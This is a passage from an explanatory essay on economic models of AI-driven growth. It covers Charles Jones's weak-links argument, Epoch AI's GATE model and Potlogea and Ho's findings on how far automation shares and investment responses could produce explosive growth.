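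Weak links reliably slow the acceleration of growth. In the second future, a simple equation with the same loop strength and starting growth would reach infinity in 23 years, but with weak links it takes about 40. In the first, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Charles Jones concludes that growth speeds up noticeably only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His example of the delay is driverless cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they first completed a desert race organised by the American military. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to the weak-links idea.

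The elasticity of 0.3 is an assumption about all tasks at all times. Tasks that look essential today may have substitutes once machines are cheap enough, as keeping ledgers by hand did. But anyone who forecasts explosive growth within a decade needs a reason to expect the remaining human tasks to disappear quickly or stop mattering, and a high r for chips is not such a reason.

### When investment responds

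Davidson and colleagues keep the share of output spent on chips constant. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment responds to what AI is worth. An imaginary planner tries to make consumption as valuable as possible over all future years. Each year, the planner decides how much output people consume and how much goes into chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides the available compute between training better models and running existing ones.

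Training determines the fraction of tasks, f, that AI can do. This fraction rises in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used in the largest training run, until it reaches 100%. Running the trained models supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. Tasks are complementary, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, and expanding the stock of chips or machines rapidly costs extra. Total factor productivity never improves, so the economic model leaves out the fourth term in Davidson and colleagues' condition.

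Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's standard settings, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They had expected complementary tasks to have a stronger effect.

Automating 30% of tasks can cause a burst of growth but not, by itself, an explosion. With an elasticity of 0.6, machines that do 30% of the tasks can raise the effective amount of labour at most 2.5-fold, which allows about five years of growth at 20%. After that, growth has to come from automating further tasks. In GATE that always happens, because the model's builders assume that enough compute can automate every task. Jones and Tonetti leave open whether every task can be automated. This difference in assumptions probably explains more of the disagreement than the difference between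 elasticities of 0.3 and 0.6.

Potlogea and Ho also tried three changes that make the model more conservative. The planner sees only a tenth of the effect of research spending, as a firm might if rivals captured most of the benefit. Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. Workers who lose their jobs to AI never find other work. With all three changes, the model economy still grows by 12% a year at 40% automation, and growth becomes explosive near 100%.

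The model is least convincing on investment. With the standard settings, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Limiting the benefit from research hardly changes this figure, and adding investors' doubts lowers it only to about 15%. Actual spending on AI compute in 2026 is about 0.5% of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, since automating all labour would be worth much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers now earn. They also admit they can't fully explain the gap, and that investors may see problems the model omits.

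Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets AI replace people in every task without robots or any other extra equipment, as Epoch AI concedes in the post announcing the model. An investor who knows that a trained model needs equipment to do physical work such as bricklaying has a good reason not to spend a quarter of world output on chips. Leaving out other technologies, by contrast, biases the model towards slower growth. Epoch AI warns that the outputs are not its forecasts, and that odd results may only mean the program failed to find the best plan.

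Allowing investment to respond changes the timing of an explosion more than the threshold for one. If the economy raised its spending on chips from 0.5% to 10% of output, it would eventually have 20 times as many chips as it would otherwise. That could bring an explosion forward by years, and the additional training might automate more tasks. But the share of output spent on chips has a limit, and once it stops rising, chip spending again grows only as fast as output. The strength of the loop then depends, as before, on the automation shares and the values of r.
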